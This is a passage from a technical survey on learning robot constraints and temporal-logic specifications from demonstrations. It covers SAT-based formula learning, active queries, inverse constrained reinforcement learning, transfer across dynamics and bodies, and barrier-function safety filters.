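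Their main test was setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces and a centrepiece that the demonstrators' wrists had to avoid. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the wrists in 71 demonstrations by six people. The correct formula required the wrists to stay clear of the centrepiece, all the pieces for the meal to reach their places, and the dinner plate, small plate and bowl to be placed in that order. They measured success by the number of clauses the learned and correct formulas shared, divided by the number of distinct clauses in the two formulas combined.

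This similarity exceeded 90%. With the prior that allows several chains, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had an extra rule that the fork goes down before the spoon, which only four demonstrations broke.

The KL score would not have rejected it either. If people placed the two pieces in random order, the fork would come first half the time, so 67 cases out of 71 give a score of about 34. People usually placed the fork first, but the task didn't require it. Demonstrations can show that people do something consistently, but a program needs other information to learn whether they have to. Shah, Kamath and colleagues regard extra orderings as harmless in the sense that a robot that follows them still sets the table correctly, though this is no longer true if someone hands the robot the spoon first.

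Inference took ten minutes with five demonstrations of a simulated navigation task and 90 minutes with 50. An older algorithm that searches temporal-logic formulas in order of length had not finished after 24 hours when it had to find five clauses.

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), a journal version, also learns from examples of failure. Failures give little information about a long formula, because a formula with N clauses rejects 2^N − 1 of the 2^N combinations of satisfied and violated clauses. With four clauses, a failure that the formula correctly rejects is only 16/15 times as likely as it would be if each clause were satisfied or violated at random. The paper also applies the method to simulated air-combat training with up to 36 aircraft, where a mission commander judged whether each mission had met its objectives.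 Nobody knew the correct formula, so Shah and colleagues compared the program's judgements with the commander's on unseen missions and found good agreement.

People may also find it easier to demonstrate a rule than to state it. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) compared the rules that people expressed by arranging objects, writing a formal specification and describing the task in ordinary language. It checked all three against the twelve rules behind a set of prepared demonstrations. Each of the first three rules appeared in 80% to 86% of people's formal specifications, but each of the other nine appeared in at most 20%. For every rule, more people followed it in their demonstrations than included it in either kind of description. Some of this difference may be coincidence, since an arrangement can satisfy a rule that its maker never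 had in mind.

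## Finding temporal-logic formulas with solvers and queries

DISS and the template method of Shah, Kamath and colleagues search for likely formulas by random sampling, so they can miss the best one. Exact methods cover every formula up to a given size, and either return one that fits the examples or prove that none exists. But they usually need examples of failure as well as success.

### A formula as a SAT problem

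*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) gives a method for finding the smallest LTL formula that accepts every trace in one set and rejects every trace in another. A trace is the sequence of labels along a run, and the size of a formula is the number of its distinct subformulas. For example, ¬door U key has size 4, counting door, ¬door, key and the whole formula. The method uses a SAT solver to search for a formula of size 1, then size 2, and so on, and stops at the first size that has a solution.

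Take three traces of the robot:

- accepted: "key, door"
- accepted: "plain, plain, key, door"
- rejected: "plain, door, key"

For size n, the SAT problem describes an unknown formula as n numbered nodes. Each node is either a proposition or an operator applied to nodes with lower numbers. There are three kinds of variables:

- x(i, λ) is true if node i carries the symbol λ.
- l(i, j) and r(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right operand of node i.
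- y(i, t), with a separate set for each trace, is true if the part of the formula at node i holds at step t.

The conditions require each node to have exactly one symbol and the y variables to follow the meaning of the operators. For instance, if node i is "¬" with operand j, then y(i, t) must be the opposite of y(j, t) at every step. The top node must also be true at the first step of each accepted trace and false at the first step of each rejected one.

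No formula of size 1 or 2 fits the three traces. "F key" and "F door", for example, accept all of them. At size 3 the solver can choose door for node 1, G for node 2 and F for node 3, with these y values:

| Node | key, door | plain, plain, key, door | plain, door, key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: door | 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 2: G door | 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 |
| 3: F G door | 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 |

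On a finite trace, F G door means only that the run ends at the door. A second rejected trace, "plain, door", rules out this formula and every other formula of size 3. At size 4, both ¬door U key and X door → key fit, where X means "at the next step". The second formula means that if the robot is at the door on the second step, it must have been at the key on the first. The solver may return either. Neider and Gavran's program can list further solutions, but it does not rank formulas of the same size.

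Limiting the formula's size is essential. Without a limit, there is always a formula that lists how each accepted trace differs from each rejected one, but it is no use for classifying new traces.

Neider and Gavran tested the program on 192 sets of random traces, which they labelled with common LTL patterns. It often ran out of time on sets whose traces totalled more than about 2,000 steps. A second version solves the SAT problem for a few traces at a time and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With the best settings it finished all 192 sets, in 21 seconds on average, but its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large.

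Long running times are hard to avoid because the problem is NP-complete in general. The translation into SAT shows that it is in NP, and Bordais, Neider and Roy proved the hardness in *Learning temporal properties is NP-hard* (2023). *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2021) proves NP-completeness even for many versions of LTL that allow only some of the operators. Faster programs exist, and Neider and Roy consider one that runs on graphics processors perhaps the most scalable, but it does not guarantee the smallest formula.

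### When every example is a success

Demonstrations seldom include failures, and having an operator crash a robot to record one is undesirable. Without rejected traces, the search stops immediately at the formula "true", which accepts every trace.

One remedy is to prefer the formula that accepts the fewest traces. According to Neider and Roy, *Learning interpretable temporal properties from positive examples only* (2023) sets a maximum formula size and searches for a formula within that limit that accepts all the demonstrations. No stricter formula within the limit may also accept them all. To find stricter formulas, the program generates its own rejected traces until no stricter formula is left. For the two accepted traces above, F G door would replace F door at size 3. With a large enough limit, the program would return a formula that accepts only those two traces, so the user's choice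 of size largely determines how strict the answer is.

Random behaviour can also take the place of failures. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* uses it to learn rules about space instead of time, such as "every orange touches another orange to the north or south". The program lists every rule of a given form that all of a person's arrangements satisfy. It then places the objects at random to estimate how likely each rule is to hold in all the arrangements by chance, and keeps the rule only if that probability is below 5%. Suppose each of eight arrangements contains two oranges. If half of all randomly placed oranges obey a rule, the probability is 0.5¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536, so the program keeps the rule. If 90% obey it, the probability is 0.19, so the program discards it.

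Thirty-five people saw eight prepared arrangements and made eight of their own that followed the same patterns. The researchers then generated two arrangements for each person, one from the rules inferred from that person's arrangements and one from the rules the person had written in the formal language. People mostly agreed that the arrangement from the inferred rules matched their patterns and disagreed that the one from their written rules did. The calculation treats the objects as independent, which is not always realistic.

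### Cheaper trajectories as failures

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, derive the missing failures from what the demonstrator could have done more cheaply. As in their work on constraints, a trajectory that costs less than a near-optimal demonstration must break some requirement. Here the requirement is the formula:

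1. Start with formulas of size 1.
2. Find a formula of the current size that accepts the demonstrations and rejects every failure collected so far. If there is none, increase the size by one and try again.
3. Plan a trajectory that satisfies this formula and costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ, where δ again allows for an imperfect demonstrator.
4. If the planner finds one, the formula is wrong. Add the trajectory to the failures and return to step 2. Otherwise, return the formula.

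Suppose the cost is the number of moves and δ is zero. "F door" is ruled out because the robot can reach the door in two moves across the wet cell, while the operator took eight. F key ∧ F door ∧ G ¬wet is not ruled out, although it leaves out the order, because its shortest run also takes eight moves. Going to the door first would take ten. A demonstration that starts next to the door, on B5, rules out this formula. The operator walks away to the key and comes back, which takes 11 moves, while opening the door first and then fetching the key would take seven.

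The mixed-integer program can also learn where each proposition holds, for example which box in space counts as "at the door". It applies the KKT conditions to the demonstrations and solves for the boxes and the formula together. Locally optimal movement is enough to learn the boxes but not the formula, because efficient movement between pointless stops is also consistent with the formula "true", which every trajectory satisfies.

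Chou and colleagues prove that the loop returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, provided that such a formula exists and the planner always finds a lower-cost trajectory when there is one. Their planner for robots with complicated dynamics is not guaranteed to find such a trajectory. If the weights in the cost function are also unknown, the search may never end.

They tested the method on a seven-joint robot arm and a quadrotor. The arm had to fill a cup, grasp it and deliver it, keeping it upright after the grasp. They also learned one shared task structure from demonstrations in different environments, and their method outperformed earlier ones that learn only from successful examples.

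### Thresholds and times

Many robot requirements involve quantities such as speed. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with inequalities on continuous signals and gives the operators time limits. For example, G[0,60] (speed ≤ 0.5) limits the speed to 0.5 for the first 60 seconds, and F[0,30] (distance ≤ 0.2) requires the robot to come within 0.2 metres of the door in the first 30 seconds.

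An STL formula also has a margin, often called its robustness, which is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it does not:

- The margin of x ≤ c is c − x.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- G takes the smallest margin in its time interval, and F takes the largest.

To fit the parameters, a user usually writes a template with unknown numbers, such as G (speed ≤ c). A program then lowers c until a demonstration's margin reaches zero. If three demonstrations have top speeds of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.47, the result is c = 0.47.

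A template with two unknowns may have no single strictest answer. For example, if a robot is 0.5 metres from the door after 12 seconds and 0.1 metres after 20, the template F[0,T] (distance ≤ d) fits exactly with either T = 12 and d = 0.5 or T = 20 and d = 0.1. Neither formula is stricter than the other.

A tight fit can also produce limits that don't exist. If the three drivers had no reason to go faster than 0.47, the real limit may be much higher. The KKT conditions would then not determine the limit, which is why Chou and colleagues doubt that tightness is the best criterion for demonstrators who pursue a goal. When failed runs are available, a program can instead choose thresholds that separate them from the good runs. Neider and Roy report that most work on STL fixes the form of the formula or fits its time intervals, and that only a few methods search for formulas of any structure.

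### Errors in the traces

A single wrong label can make the true formula inconsistent with the examples. If the mistake is in the verdict, such as a good trace marked as rejected, a MaxSAT solver can help by finding a formula that violates as few examples as possible. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) addresses mistakes inside the trace, such as a sensor failing to detect the key.

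One approach replaces each recorded trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most k true-or-false entries. The formula must accept at least one member of the group for each accepted trace and reject at least one member of the group for each rejected trace, except for a tolerated share of groups. A ten-step trace with three propositions has 30 entries, so its group grows quickly, from 31 members for k = 1 to 466 for k = 2.

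Fahim and colleagues compared their method with a MaxSAT program given the same user hints about which propositions must appear. In ten test cases, neither method recovered the exact formula, and in four of them both returned the same formula. One true rule was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), meaning that the air conditioning must be on one step after a room is both hot and occupied. In three of the four tests of this rule, Fahim and colleagues' method returned G(AC → occupied), which reverses the implication and omits the temperature condition.

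They judge their formulas to be closer to the truth overall, but by inspection rather than with a numerical measure. The answers are probably too simple partly because a formula has to be right about only one member of each group, which lets smaller formulas pass.

### Choosing which trace to ask about

Better examples can resolve ambiguity that a solver cannot. The formulas ¬door U key and X door → key both fit the four traces above, but the first rejects "plain, plain, door" and the second accepts it. A person who says whether this run is acceptable therefore eliminates one of them.

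*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) builds a learner on this idea. The learner keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the answers so far. It compares its current guess with a rival from the list, finds a trace on which they disagree and asks the person to judge that trace. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking the person. Unlike L*, it never requires the person to approve a whole formula.

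Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas, 16 of them in four simulated environments such as a taxi task. A program that knew the target gave the verdicts in place of a person. Starting from ten labelled traces, the learner found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs when it checked every rival formula. Counting the initial ten, it used an average of 16.2 verdicts when any trace was allowed and 12.5 in the environments. Formulas count as equivalent in an environment if they agree on every trace that can occur there. For example, "deliver" and "pick up, then deliver" are equivalent in the taxi task because the taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up.

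When the learner stopped early, checking just the three most promising rivals in each round, it found the target in only 40 to 64 of the 80 environment runs, depending on how it ordered the rivals. Testing each formula on 60 random runs exposed only 3 of the 135 wrong answers.

The person can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of verdicts by up to 16% when the learner used them to narrow the search. Wrong hints used this way lowered the success rate to between 54% and 74%. Using hints only to decide which rivals to check first was safe but saved hardly any verdicts.

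The tests set the learner's size limit to one more than the target's size, which a real user would not know. Raising the limit from 8 to 9 increased the time for the largest targets from about 9 to 70 seconds and the memory to 3.4 gigabytes. No humans took part, and the simulated person never made a mistake about a trace.

### Formulas about probabilities

On a slippery floor, a good policy sometimes gets wet and a bad one sometimes stays dry, so no formula can accept every run of the good policy and reject every run of the bad one. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote et al., 2025) therefore classifies whole policies instead of single traces. Its formulas have the form P>0.9[G ¬wet], which means the policy stays dry with probability above 0.9.

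The program receives good and bad policies, each represented as a Markov chain, which gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. It computes how likely each policy is to satisfy each LTL formula, starting with the smallest formulas. If the lowest probability among the good policies exceeds the highest among the bad ones by more than 0.05, the program returns the formula with a threshold halfway between those two probabilities. Otherwise it also tries combinations of several formulas.

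Roy and colleagues tested this on a simulated frozen lake, where the agent often slips sideways. Ten good policies were trained to reach a campsite and avoid holes, and ten bad ones only to reach the campsite. In under two seconds, the program returned P>0.76[G ¬hole].

This formula leaves out the campsite because both groups reach it. The output describes only how the groups differ, which may not cover the whole task. In another test, the good policies were nearly optimal at visiting campsite a and then campsite b, while the bad ones were less reliable at the same task. With ten policies in total, the program returned only a condition on reaching b. With 20 or more, its formulas required reaching both campsites but never specified the order.

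## Transfer to new rewards, dynamics and bodies

The formula P>0.76[G ¬hole] is of little use if it holds only on the frozen lake where the program learned it. Researchers often justify inferring constraints or formulas by arguing that they transfer to new situations better than rewards do. Whether they do depends on what changes: the reward, the dynamics, the robot's body or the layout of the environment.

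### A penalty that was only just big enough

Suppose two paths lead to a goal. The shorter one is worth 10 but crosses a forbidden cell, and the longer one is worth 9. The expert takes the longer path. A method that corrects the reward can explain this choice with a penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden cell, since 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 is less than 9. If roadworks then reduce the value of the longer path to 8, the agent crosses the forbidden cell, because the penalised path scores 8.5. An agent that learned "never enter this cell" takes the longer path regardless of its value.

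Any penalty above 1 fits the demonstrations as well as 1.5 does, and a penalty of 100 would have kept the agent out both before and after the roadworks. The demonstrations show only that the penalty outweighs the temptation in the old environment, not how large it must be in a new one. Sometimes no single penalty fits even the training tasks, as with the two motors of Lindner and colleagues.

Yue et al. study this choice in general by comparing ICRL with inverse reward correction, their name for the reduction to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning that Hugessen and colleagues proposed. One example is a two-by-five grid with a reward of 10 at the goal and γ = 0.7. The direct route crosses a forbidden cell, and the detour takes two more moves. Where the routes split, the direct route is worth 0.7² · 10 = 4.9 and the detour 0.7⁴ · 10 ≈ 2.4, so a penalty of 3 is enough to keep the agent on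 the detour. Yue et al. then double the reward at the goal and make some of the moves random. The doubling alone makes the penalty too small, because the direct route is now worth 9.8 − 3 = 6.8 and the detour 4.8.

### What the safety guarantee covers

For hard constraints, Yue et al. prove that every cost function consistent with the expert's behaviour keeps the agent away from certain state-action pairs in the new environment. These are the pairs that would have earned more than the expert's behaviour in the old environment and would also do so in the new one. Yue et al. also give conditions under which a reward correction fails on the same pairs.

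The guarantee does not cover every constraint. If a forbidden state-action pair offered no advantage in the old environment, the expert's avoidance of it is no evidence of a rule, and the pair counts as allowed under Yue et al.'s definition of a consistent cost function. In the three-corridor example, corridor 3 was worth less than the corridor the demonstrators took. If corridor 3 is closed and a new reward makes it the best of the three, a cost function learned from the old demonstrations lets the agent enter it.

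Soft constraints weaken the guarantee further. When the limit is above zero, an agent may enter a state with positive cost as long as its discounted total cost stays within the limit, so new dynamics can let it enter a forbidden state without exceeding the limit. According to Yue et al., a change in dynamics can undermine a learned cost, while a change in either dynamics or reward can undermine a reward correction. Practical ICRL with neural networks is closer to the soft case than it looks, because Malik and colleagues had to set their limit slightly above zero to make training possible.

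The price of learning a constraint is more data. Yue et al. assume that the learner can query any state-action pair and receive a next state and an expert action. Their bounds on the number of queries needed for accuracy ε are, leaving out logarithms and constants,

reward correction: S·A / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

cost function: S·A / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The bounds differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The extra queries go into estimating which untried actions would have beaten the expert, since only those must carry a cost. Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't prove that ICRL needs that much more data, but reward correction did converge faster in Yue et al.'s experiments.

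Those experiments used four small grids. In the old environments, the reward at the goal was 1 and 5% of the agent's actions were random. In the new ones, the rewards were 2, 7, 7 and 15, and 10% of actions were random. Agents that used the transferred reward corrections entered forbidden cells, while agents that used the transferred cost functions stayed out and earned about as much as the expert. The test puts reward corrections at a disadvantage because it increases the reward without scaling the penalty. Someone who knew the reward had grown sevenfold could multiply the penalty by seven. Treating the learned penalty as a constraint, with a multiplier that training adjusts, does this automatically.

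Safety is also easy to achieve by forbidding everything the expert did not do. Yue et al. therefore also bound how much reward the agent loses in the new environment, assuming that the true constraint stays the same and that the expert's policy is random enough to visit every allowed state:

ε = (2/η) · max( d₁² · sin²θ / 2, 2ε₁/σ ).

Here d₁ is the error in the learned cost, θ is an angle measuring how much the new dynamics differ from the old, and ε₁ is the reward lost under the new reward with the old dynamics. The constants η and σ depend on the problem. If the dynamics do not change, θ is zero and only ε₁ matters. Errors in the learned cost do more harm the more the new dynamics differ from the old.

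### When a reward carries over

Rewards can also transfer, under conditions that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) derive in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the constraints are known and the learner infers the reward, which is the reverse of the usual setup. Many rewards fit the expert's behaviour, so they ask when all of them lead to the same behaviour after the dynamics or constraints change.

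One source of trouble is potential shaping. Give every state s an arbitrary number η(s), and add

η(s) − γ · E[ η(s′) ]

to the reward, where E averages over the next states s′ that follow from the action. This never changes which policy is best, because what the agent gains on leaving a state it has already paid on entering. But the average uses the old dynamics. Suppose γ = 0.9 and η is 10 at one cell and 0 elsewhere. Any action that leads to that cell costs 9, and the next action pays 10. If the floor plan changes so that a new door leads to the cell, going through that door costs nothing and still pays 10 one step later. The agent then goes there for no good reason.

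Active limits add a second ambiguity. Suppose an expert has a single state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2, and may choose the better action at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, a maximum-entropy expert would choose it with probability e² / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.88, so the limit holds the rate at 0.75. A learner that ignores the limit infers from the three-to-one ratio of choices that the better action's advantage is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 instead of 2. If the limit no longer applies, an agent with this inferred reward still chooses the better action only 75% of the time, while the expert would choose it 88% of the time. A learner that knows about the limit avoids this mistake but can conclude only that the advantage is at least 1.1, because any larger advantage would produce the same behavior under the limit.

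Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that learned rewards generalise to all nearby dynamics and to any limits on the safety costs only if the data determine the reward up to an added constant. The data never do this when the reward is unrestricted and the environment has more than one state. The reward can instead be restricted to a weighted sum of chosen features. If no such sum, apart from zero, equals a combination of a shaping term and the safety costs, the learner recovers the expert's reward exactly. For example, "in the wet cell" could not be both a reward feature and a safety cost, because the data could not distinguish the two.

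They tested this on a 36-cell grid with two cells of positive reward and two areas, each of which the agent could occupy at most 2% of the time. The table gives the loss in the expert's objective, first with the original limits and then with the limits lifted. Both columns are based on the expert's exact behaviour, not on a finite set of recordings.

| Learner | Cells that may carry a reward | Original limits | Limits lifted |
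|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits | 20 on the edge | about 0 | about 0 |
| Knows the limits | all 36 | about 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits | 20 on the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits | all 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the learner had a reward on every cell and lost only 0.010 in training. It did this by building the limits into the reward, where they remained after the real limits were removed. Keeping the reward and constraints separate therefore also helps the reward transfer.

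### New dynamics

A car and a truck driving towards a wall have the same failure set, the wall, but can have different backward reachable tubes (the sets of states from which failure is inevitable). A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 · 8) = 25 metres to stop, so at that speed its tube begins 25 metres from the wall. A truck at the same speed that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres, so its tube begins 50 metres from the wall.

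*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) begins with a lemma that an expert has exactly the same optimal policies whether the constraint is to avoid the failure set or to avoid its whole backward reachable tube. The tube contains the failure set and the states from which failure is unavoidable, so an expert who avoids either one also avoids the other. Safe demonstrations from one system are therefore not enough to determine which constraint the expert was following.

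The main theorem states that a single exact round of constraint learning returns the tube:

1. Train a maximum-entropy policy with no constraint.
2. Train a classifier to separate the policy's states from the expert's. The ideal classifier gives each state the score ln( ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s) ), where ρ is how often each of them visits s.

The unconstrained policy visits every state at least sometimes. The expert never visits the tube, so the score there is infinite. If the expert visits every state outside the tube, the score is finite at all of those states.

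That condition is hard to meet, as is the requirement of a perfect solver for both steps. A real expert leaves much of the safe region unvisited, but demonstrations of many tasks only have to cover it between them.

The experiment applied Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to a simulated car whose state is its position and heading. In about 200 demonstrations, the car drove around a round obstacle from different starts to different goals. An agile and a sluggish version of the car had the same nominal forward speed of 0.6. The agile car could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 and the sluggish one by up to 0.7, so they could back away at 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. A numerical solver computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million points. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle, while the sluggish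 car's was much larger. The constraints learned from the two cars resembled their respective tubes, not the obstacle alone. Earlier work often used agile systems, which may be why the difference between the tube and the obstacle went unnoticed.

Transferring a constraint from a sluggish system to an agile one makes the agile system's behaviour too conservative. A car that follows the truck's constraint must stay 50 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, although 25 metres would be enough. On a narrow road, the constraint may rule out every route.

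In the opposite direction, the car's constraint works for the truck if the truck's planner looks ahead using the truck's own dynamics. At 40 metres and 20 metres per second, the truck is outside the car's tube but can no longer stop in time. A controller that checks only the current state would detect no violation, but a planner that simulates the truck's braking finds that every continuation enters the car's tube, and so never lets the truck reach that state.

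The paper claims this clean transfer only for a system so agile that its tube equals the failure set, and it predicts that a constraint from a moderately agile system will make a sluggish one too cautious. This looks too pessimistic when the sluggish system can do nothing that the agile one cannot, as with the paper's two cars. In that case the constraint rules out none of the sluggish system's safe plans, because any plan that enters the agile system's tube would end in a crash even for the agile system. A transferred constraint can rule out safe plans when the two systems are agile in different ways, such as when one brakes hard and the other turns sharply. These conclusions all come from reasoning about sets, since the experiment did not train a policy for one car under the other's constraint.

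The paper proposes two remedies. The first is to define the constraint on features that the new system can match and that do not depend on the dynamics, such as the distance to the nearest tree. The second is to collect demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learn a constraint from each, and forbid only the states that every learned constraint forbids. For the car and the truck, this gives the car's tube, so the truck's demonstrations add nothing. The second remedy helps when each system can escape from some states that trap the others.

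### Barrier functions from inferred constraints

A learned constraint's dependence on the dynamics does no harm if the constraint is used only on the system that supplied the demonstrations. The dependence can help, because a safety controller needs the tube and would otherwise have to compute it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (October 2025) uses learned constraints in this way.

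A control barrier function B is positive where the system is safe, and the controller may choose only actions that satisfy

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer B is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so the system never crosses the boundary. A safety filter takes the action that an ordinary controller proposes and replaces it with the nearest action that meets this condition. The method learns a constraint from demonstrations, uses it to label the states of simulated runs as safe or unsafe, and trains a neural network for B on those labels.

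The table gives collision and success rates on four simulated systems. For comparison, it includes the same kind of network trained on the true labels, and ROCBF, an older method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe.

| System | Inferred labels | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot and obstacle | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% | 0% / 9.8% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% | 5.0% / 95.0% |
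| Car and obstacle | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% | 69.3% / 6.4% |
| Quadrotor and ground | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% | 75.0% / 0% |

Filters trained on inferred labels performed nearly as well as those trained on true labels, except on the quadrotor. Part of that gap comes from the shortcut of training B only in the last round. Training B in every round gave the quadrotor a 9.3% collision rate and an 87.6% success rate. Results also depended heavily on the score above which a state counted as unsafe. Every filter was tested on the system that supplied its demonstrations, so the tests provide no evidence about transfer to other dynamics. The tube result implies that a filter learned on a sluggish quadrotor would restrict an agile one unnecessarily.

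### New bodies

Many rules belong to the environment and not to the robot, such as a speed limit that applies to every vehicle on a road. Malik and colleagues tested whether a constraint learned from one robot works for another. They used the ant-like robot to learn a rule that forbids positions below −3, then applied the rule to the same ant with two legs disabled and to a point robot with a new reward for moving counter-clockwise around a circle of radius 10. About 40% of that circle lies beyond the limit, so the constraint rules out much of the path that the reward encourages.

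Only the agents with constraints from ICRL reached expert performance. Agents with constraints from the GAIL variant, or from a plain classifier that separates expert from ordinary trajectories, never broke the rule. However, they earned even less than an agent that ignored the rule, although breaking it ended the episode immediately. Both baselines forbade so much that the robots could hardly do their tasks. The GAIL variant had matched ICRL in the original environment, so a good score there did not show that the constraint was right.

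Most of the ant's 113 state variables describe its own body and mean nothing for the point robot, so Malik and colleagues retrained the constraint on the ant's horizontal position alone. They could do this because they knew which variables the two robots shared. Using only position also kept the network from attributing an effect of position to a leg angle. In effect, they applied by hand the remedy of choosing features that do not depend on the dynamics.

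*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* repeats the two transfers with ten random seeds. Its method did slightly better than Malik and colleagues', and both beat the GAIL variant and VICRL by a large margin on reward and violations. VICRL had mostly won the earlier benchmark, where each policy ran in the environment its constraint came from, so success on the original robot is a poor guide to which constraints transfer.

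The tray experiment by Jang and colleagues also depended on a feature with a fixed meaning, since a tilt of 15 degrees is the same for a bar and a T-shaped object. But some rules change with the body. In Qiao and colleagues' work, for example, cars and trucks have different following distances.

### New layouts and new instructions

The constraint "never enter A4" doesn't transfer to a floor where the puddle is somewhere else. The formula (¬door U key) ∧ F door ∧ G ¬wet doesn't refer to cells, so it applies to any floor on which the robot can recognise the key, the door and wet patches. Only the labelling function has to change. A reward machine transfers in the same way because its transitions depend on labels. Park and colleagues' rule about the centre line of a pipe carried over to curved pipes for the same reason.

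Reward machines also avoid the problem with shaping. The equivalent machine that also rewards the robot for picking up the key is a shaped version of the original, but the added reward depends on the node the machine actually reaches, not on an average over the old dynamics. It therefore leads to the same behaviour as the original on every floor, as long as γ stays the same.

A formula can still work in one place and fail in another. For example, F key ∧ F door ∧ G ¬wet doesn't specify the order of the key and the door. It works when the robot starts on A3 but not when it starts next to the door. Learned labels also make transfer harder, because the numbered labels in Shehab and colleagues' latest method belong to particular cells of one floor.

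Even a correct formula is useful only if the new robot can carry it out. Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, tested this step with formulas that they wrote by hand and that the robot had never met in training. Methods that train on pairs of formulas and demonstrations need enormous numbers of them, because four propositions already allow 4⁵ = 1,024 ordered instructions with five events. Their controller keeps the formula out of the training altogether:

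1. A network trained on demonstrations proposes several short action sequences.
2. A second network predicts, for each proposal, which propositions will hold the next time any of them changes.
3. The automaton for the formula turns each prediction into probabilities for its next node q′. The score of a proposal is the sum of P(q′) · γ^d(q′), where d(q′) is the number of transitions from q′ to success. Dead ends count as zero.
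4. The robot carries out the best proposal, observes the actual labels, updates the node and starts again.

Suppose the robot has no key yet and γ is 0.9. A proposal that is certain to lead to the key scores 0.9, because one transition remains. One that is equally likely to lead to the key or the wet cell scores 0.45.

In a simple navigation task, the controller trained on 10,000 runs, each to a single coloured region. It then completed every test run for sequences of up to five regions and for three more complicated formulas, including one that requires visiting all four regions repeatedly. The best older method completed 18%, 12% and 60% of runs on those three formulas. On a simulated arm with a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door, the controller averaged 94.3% on six composite instructions after training on six hours of human play. A real arm learned from 130 demonstrations of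 picking up a box and pouring from it, then alternated between two bowls for three full cycles in all five trials.

A formula may be hard to carry out even when the planned states satisfy it. Two of the older methods planned sequences of states that satisfied the single-goal formulas every time, but the actions that came with those plans rarely achieved the goals. A proposition such as "the light is on" is false both when the arm has just missed the switch and when it is moving away from it, so its truth value doesn't indicate which way to move. The second network can guide the arm because it has learned which movements tend to end with the light on.

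The controller struggles when a formula uses a proposition that was missing from training. When Zoellner and colleagues added rules such as "keep out of this region" and "keep the gripper open" at test time, the arm completed the task and obeyed the rule in only 14% of runs on average. Adjusting the actions to increase a continuous safety margin raised this to 92.7%, but that only works for rules that have such a margin, and "the light is off" has none. The controller also plans only one change of labels ahead. If one of two keys lies behind a one-way gate, it may fetch that key and be unable to get back to the door.

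## Whether structured outputs are easier to read and check than rewards

Researchers who infer constraints and formulas often claim that, besides transferring better than rewards, their results are easier for people to read and check. Zoellner and colleagues wrote their test formulas by hand, which was practical because each is short and has a fixed meaning.

### The case for a rule

Suppose an algorithm has learned the rule "never enter a wet cell" from the operator's recordings. The operator can dispute this rule, and might object that the floor is slippery only on cleaning days. An engineer can give the rule, written as a formula, to a model checker, a program that explores every run a model of the robot allows and either confirms the formula or returns a run that breaks it. A learned reward of −1.3 for cell A4 and −0.9 for cell B4 is harder to dispute, since potential shaping can change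 both numbers without changing the best policy. The engineer still needs a formula to check a policy trained on that reward.

Formulas are also easier to combine. Suppose the robot is on A3 with the key, and we have learned two rewards from different recordings. The first gives −1 per move until the robot reaches the door. The second gives −1.5 for entering the wet cell. Each produces sensible behaviour on its own. Under their sum, the wet route scores −2 − 1.5 = −3.5 and the dry detour −4, so the robot takes the wet route. If we double the second reward, the wet route scores −5 and the robot stays dry. Doubling does not change the best behaviour under the second reward alone, so we cannot tell from recordings of an optimal expert which version to add. We can join the formulas F door and G ¬wet without choosing a scale, because F door ∧ G ¬wet allows only dry routes to the door.

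Once a formula is correct, software can reliably build a controller from it. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns a sentence into an LTL formula and the formula into a controller for a model of a two-wheeled vehicle. The program found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated formulas that its solver supports, and every controller satisfied its formula.

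### Learned constraints that nobody can read

These arguments apply to rules, but most ICRL methods do not produce rules. Malik and colleagues' feasibility function for the ant is a neural network that takes 113 numbers and outputs one, so it is as unreadable as a neural reward, which has the same form.

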